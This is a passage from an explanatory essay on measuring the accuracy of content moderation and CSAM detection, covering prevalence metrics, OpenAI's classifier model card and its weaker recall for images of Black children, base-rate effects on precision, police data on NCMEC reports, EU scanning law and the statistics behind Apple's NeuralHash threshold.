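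Prevalence is a poor substitute for recall. Removing posts faster lowers prevalence even if the system catches the same posts. If each of the 855 harmful items that the judge upheld got a tenth of the usual views before removal, prevalence would be 0.023% instead of 0.0145%. Prevalence would also halve if users posted half as much harmful content and the classifier stayed the same.

Prevalence also doesn't show which stage failed. A user who scrolls past a harmful item can't tell whether it was one of the 50 missed at flagging or one of the 95 falsely dismissed. The operator can find out by looking up each harmful item from the sample in its logs, which record whether the flagger ever passed it on. This takes almost no extra work once reviewers have labelled the sample, and it gives a rough split of the misses between the two stages, weighted by views.

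Meta's figures for early 2025 show why prevalence and wrongful removals should be reported together. The company had cut back automated enforcement and reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. Over the same period, its estimate of the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Meta attributed the rise to a burst of violating posts in March, but a higher threshold for enforcement would also be expected to reduce mistakes and raise prevalence. A platform that published only its enforcement mistakes would appear to have improved without letting more violating content through.

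### OpenAI's classifier for child-abuse images

Platforms look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in two ways. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, while a classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. When either method flags an image, the platform's reviewers may examine it and report it to a clearing house, which passes the report to the police. In the United States, the clearing house is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

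In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card, a document describing a model's training, tests and weaknesses, for its new CSAM image classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety software that works with the classifier, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, so every approved user has a second stage.

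The offline tests used labelled images from past cases. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups.

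The remedy depends on why the scores are low. Under the simple normal model, abuse images of Black children score 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations below those of other groups. If harmless images of Black children also score that much lower, the classifier separates the two kinds of image equally well for every group, but its single threshold is too high for Black children. If their harmless images score the same as those of other groups, the classifier separates the two kinds less well for Black children and needs better training data or a better design. Comparing false-positive rates by group at the same threshold would distinguish the two cases. Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories do not measure how people look, which makes the cause harder to trace.

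ROOST notes that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The image figures may therefore not apply to video.

The online evaluation compared the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool on images users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flags by 48% and still catch about as many abusive images, and that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026)). The second estimate follows from the first, because if 52 flags contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9.

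This helps reviewers a lot, because they look at about half as many images. But the comparison doesn't measure recall, since both tools could miss the same abusive images, and it doesn't show absolute precision. If 10% of the old tool's flags were correct, the new tool's precision would be 19% and false alarms would fall by 53%. If 40% were correct, precision would be 77% and false alarms would fall by 80%.

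### How precision depends on the traffic

The model card explains that precision on a held-out test set can look very different on real traffic, as ROOST reports. The three companies that tested the classifier early illustrate the difficulty, because each measured something else. Newsroom America gives their results:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a strict threshold.
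- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall on one type of material.

Another service can't expect to match fal's 72% precision. At that precision, the odds that a flagged image is abusive are 2.6 to 1, and these odds are proportional to the odds of abuse in the traffic. If abuse were a tenth as common, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 20%. If it were a hundredth as common, precision would be 2.5%, and reviewers would examine 39 harmless images for every abusive one. These estimates assume that the service's harmless images are no more likely to be flagged than fal's, but on a service full of family photographs they could well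 be.

An organisation with few reviewers could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more abuse. Ranking images is often better. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a Google tool that assigns images a review priority, so that reviewers first see the images most likely to show abuse. The organisation still needs to record how far down the list its reviewers get, because they miss any abuse further down.

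### What police find relevant

Reports that reach the police have already been flagged, usually reviewed, and passed through a clearing house. Even so, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office classed 99,375 of the 205,728 reports it received from NCMEC in 2024, or 48%, as not criminally relevant under German law.

Opponents of scanning, such as former European Parliament member Patrick Breyer, cite the 48% as evidence that the system exposes huge numbers of lawful private messages. Supporters reply that a report can be irrelevant to German prosecutors without being a detection error. NCMEC works under US law, and an image that counts as abuse there can be legal in Germany. A report may also lack the information needed to identify anyone.

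According to data that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022, about 20% of the 4,192 referrals that the Irish police received from NCMEC in 2020 turned out to be CSAM, and about 11% were false positives. The remaining two thirds or so belonged to neither group. The precision of the referrals would have been about 89% if all of these had really been CSAM and about 20% if none had been, so any single precision figure from these data depends on how they are counted.

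The German figure of 52% has a similar problem. It is the whole chain's precision for "relevant to a German prosecutor", and the precision for "shows the abuse of a child" is probably higher. The figure can't be attributed to the classifier, since the reports also include hash matches and user complaints. To divide the errors, the police would have to record why they closed each report and tell the platform.

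Both sides can also be right about accuracy. If the 99,375 irrelevant reports had come from 10 billion scanned messages (an invented total), about one message in 100,000 would have led to an irrelevant report. That is a very low false-positive rate for a classifier, but it still means nearly 100,000 reports about people who had done nothing criminal under German law. Whether the scanning is proportionate depends on how much harm each of those reports does and how many children the other 106,353 reports helped, which error rates don't measure.

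### The Commission's figures on accuracy

When the European Commission proposed a permanent law on scanning in 2022, it relied partly on developers' figures. Its impact assessment cited a classifier from the non-profit Thorn that could run at 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the CSAM in a data set. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier on uploads to its own products.

Like fal's 72%, the 99.9% holds only for data with the same mix of images. If half of the test images were CSAM, the classifier's false-positive rate would be 0.08%. On a service where one image in 100,000 was CSAM, the same rates would give a precision of about 1%, or 100 false alarms for each abusive image found. A platform could still use such a classifier as a flagger, but it couldn't send the flags directly to the police.

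Data from real scanning might have settled the question, but companies reported it in different ways. In 2023, the Commission's first review of the temporary scanning rules found the data insufficient to determine definitively whether scanning was proportionate. In November 2024, the Commission adopted a standard reporting form to make the companies' data uniform (Official Journal of the European Union (2024)). A standard form helps only if companies also use the same definitions, as the platforms' DSA reports show.

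Scanning private messages is voluntary in the EU and needs an exemption from the ePrivacy directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. In July, the EU restored it until 8 April 2028 while negotiations on a permanent law continue, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. The European Parliament dropped its earlier demand that scanning continue only with review by a judge, but insisted on excluding encrypted communications (Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*).

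CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that the restored exemption leaves out encrypted messaging services. This gap in coverage is like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is deliberate and possibly much larger. If 40% of abusive images travelled through encrypted services, a system that caught 80% of the rest would catch 48% of the total. Supporters of the exclusion accept those misses because scanning encrypted messages would weaken everyone's privacy, including that of people whose messages never trigger a false alarm.

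### Apple's error budget

Apple tried to set the error rate for its detection system before building it. In August 2021 it announced software that would check photos on a user's phone for child-abuse material before they went to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple postponed the plan within a month, after privacy advocates warned that governments could make the company search for other material, and dropped it in December 2022.

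The software, NeuralHash, computed a fingerprint of each photo and compared it with fingerprints of known CSAM. Encryption would have prevented Apple from reading any matches until an account had about 30. Apple's server would then have checked the matched photos with a second kind of fingerprint, and a person would have looked at low-resolution copies. If the reviewer confirmed the matches, Apple would have closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

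Apple designed its system to have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account for review. With a billion accounts, that is fewer than one wrongful flag every thousand years. In tests on 100 million harmless photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches, according to Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021). Apple assumed a much higher false-match rate when it set the threshold at 30 matches.

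If false matches are independent, their number in an account follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the number of photos times the false-match rate per photo. The chance of at least 30 is

P = Σ e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 and so on.

For a library of a million photos and a false-match rate of one in a million, more than 30 times the rate in Apple's test, the expected number of false matches (λ) is 1. The probability of reaching the threshold of 30 by false matches alone (P) is then about 1.4 × 10⁻³³, far below the target of 10⁻¹². A threshold of 15 would also have met the target in this case. A threshold of 30 meets it as long as λ is below about 5.7, so for a more typical library of 10,000 photos, the false-match rate could be as high as one in 1,750, about 19,000 times the tested rate.

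The threshold therefore gives excellent protection if Apple underestimated the false-match rate, or if some people's photos are much more prone to false matches than average. It gives much less if false matches aren't independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. NeuralHash deliberately gives near-identical images the same fingerprint, so that cropping or resizing a known image doesn't hide it. People also take many near-identical photos, so if one photo in a burst of 30 falsely matches, the other 29 probably will too.

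Suppose each account contains ten such bursts, and the photos in each burst either all match or all fail to match. At the tested rate of three in 100 million, the chance that an account wrongly reaches the threshold is about 10 × 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 3.3 million. That is 300,000 times the budget. Among a billion accounts, about 300 would wrongly reach the threshold, before the server's second check. Counting at most one match per database entry would remove most of this problem, because a whole burst would then count as one match.

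An attacker can break the assumption more thoroughly. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made harmless-looking images with the same fingerprint as an unrelated image. Someone with access to suitable fingerprints could have sent a victim 30 such images, a case that calculations about random errors don't cover. Apple's defence was to make the stages different, as recommended earlier. It kept the second fingerprint on its server so that attackers couldn't test images against it, and the human reviewer came after that.

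Apple still deserves some credit for stating the unit (an account), the period (a year) and the target in advance. This let outsiders check the arithmetic and identify the assumption it depended on. Few of the platforms' published rates come with as much information.

Apple set a target for wrongful flags but no comparable one for misses. An account with 20 known abuse images would never have reached a reviewer. An account with thousands of new images would not have either, because hash matching finds only images already in the database.
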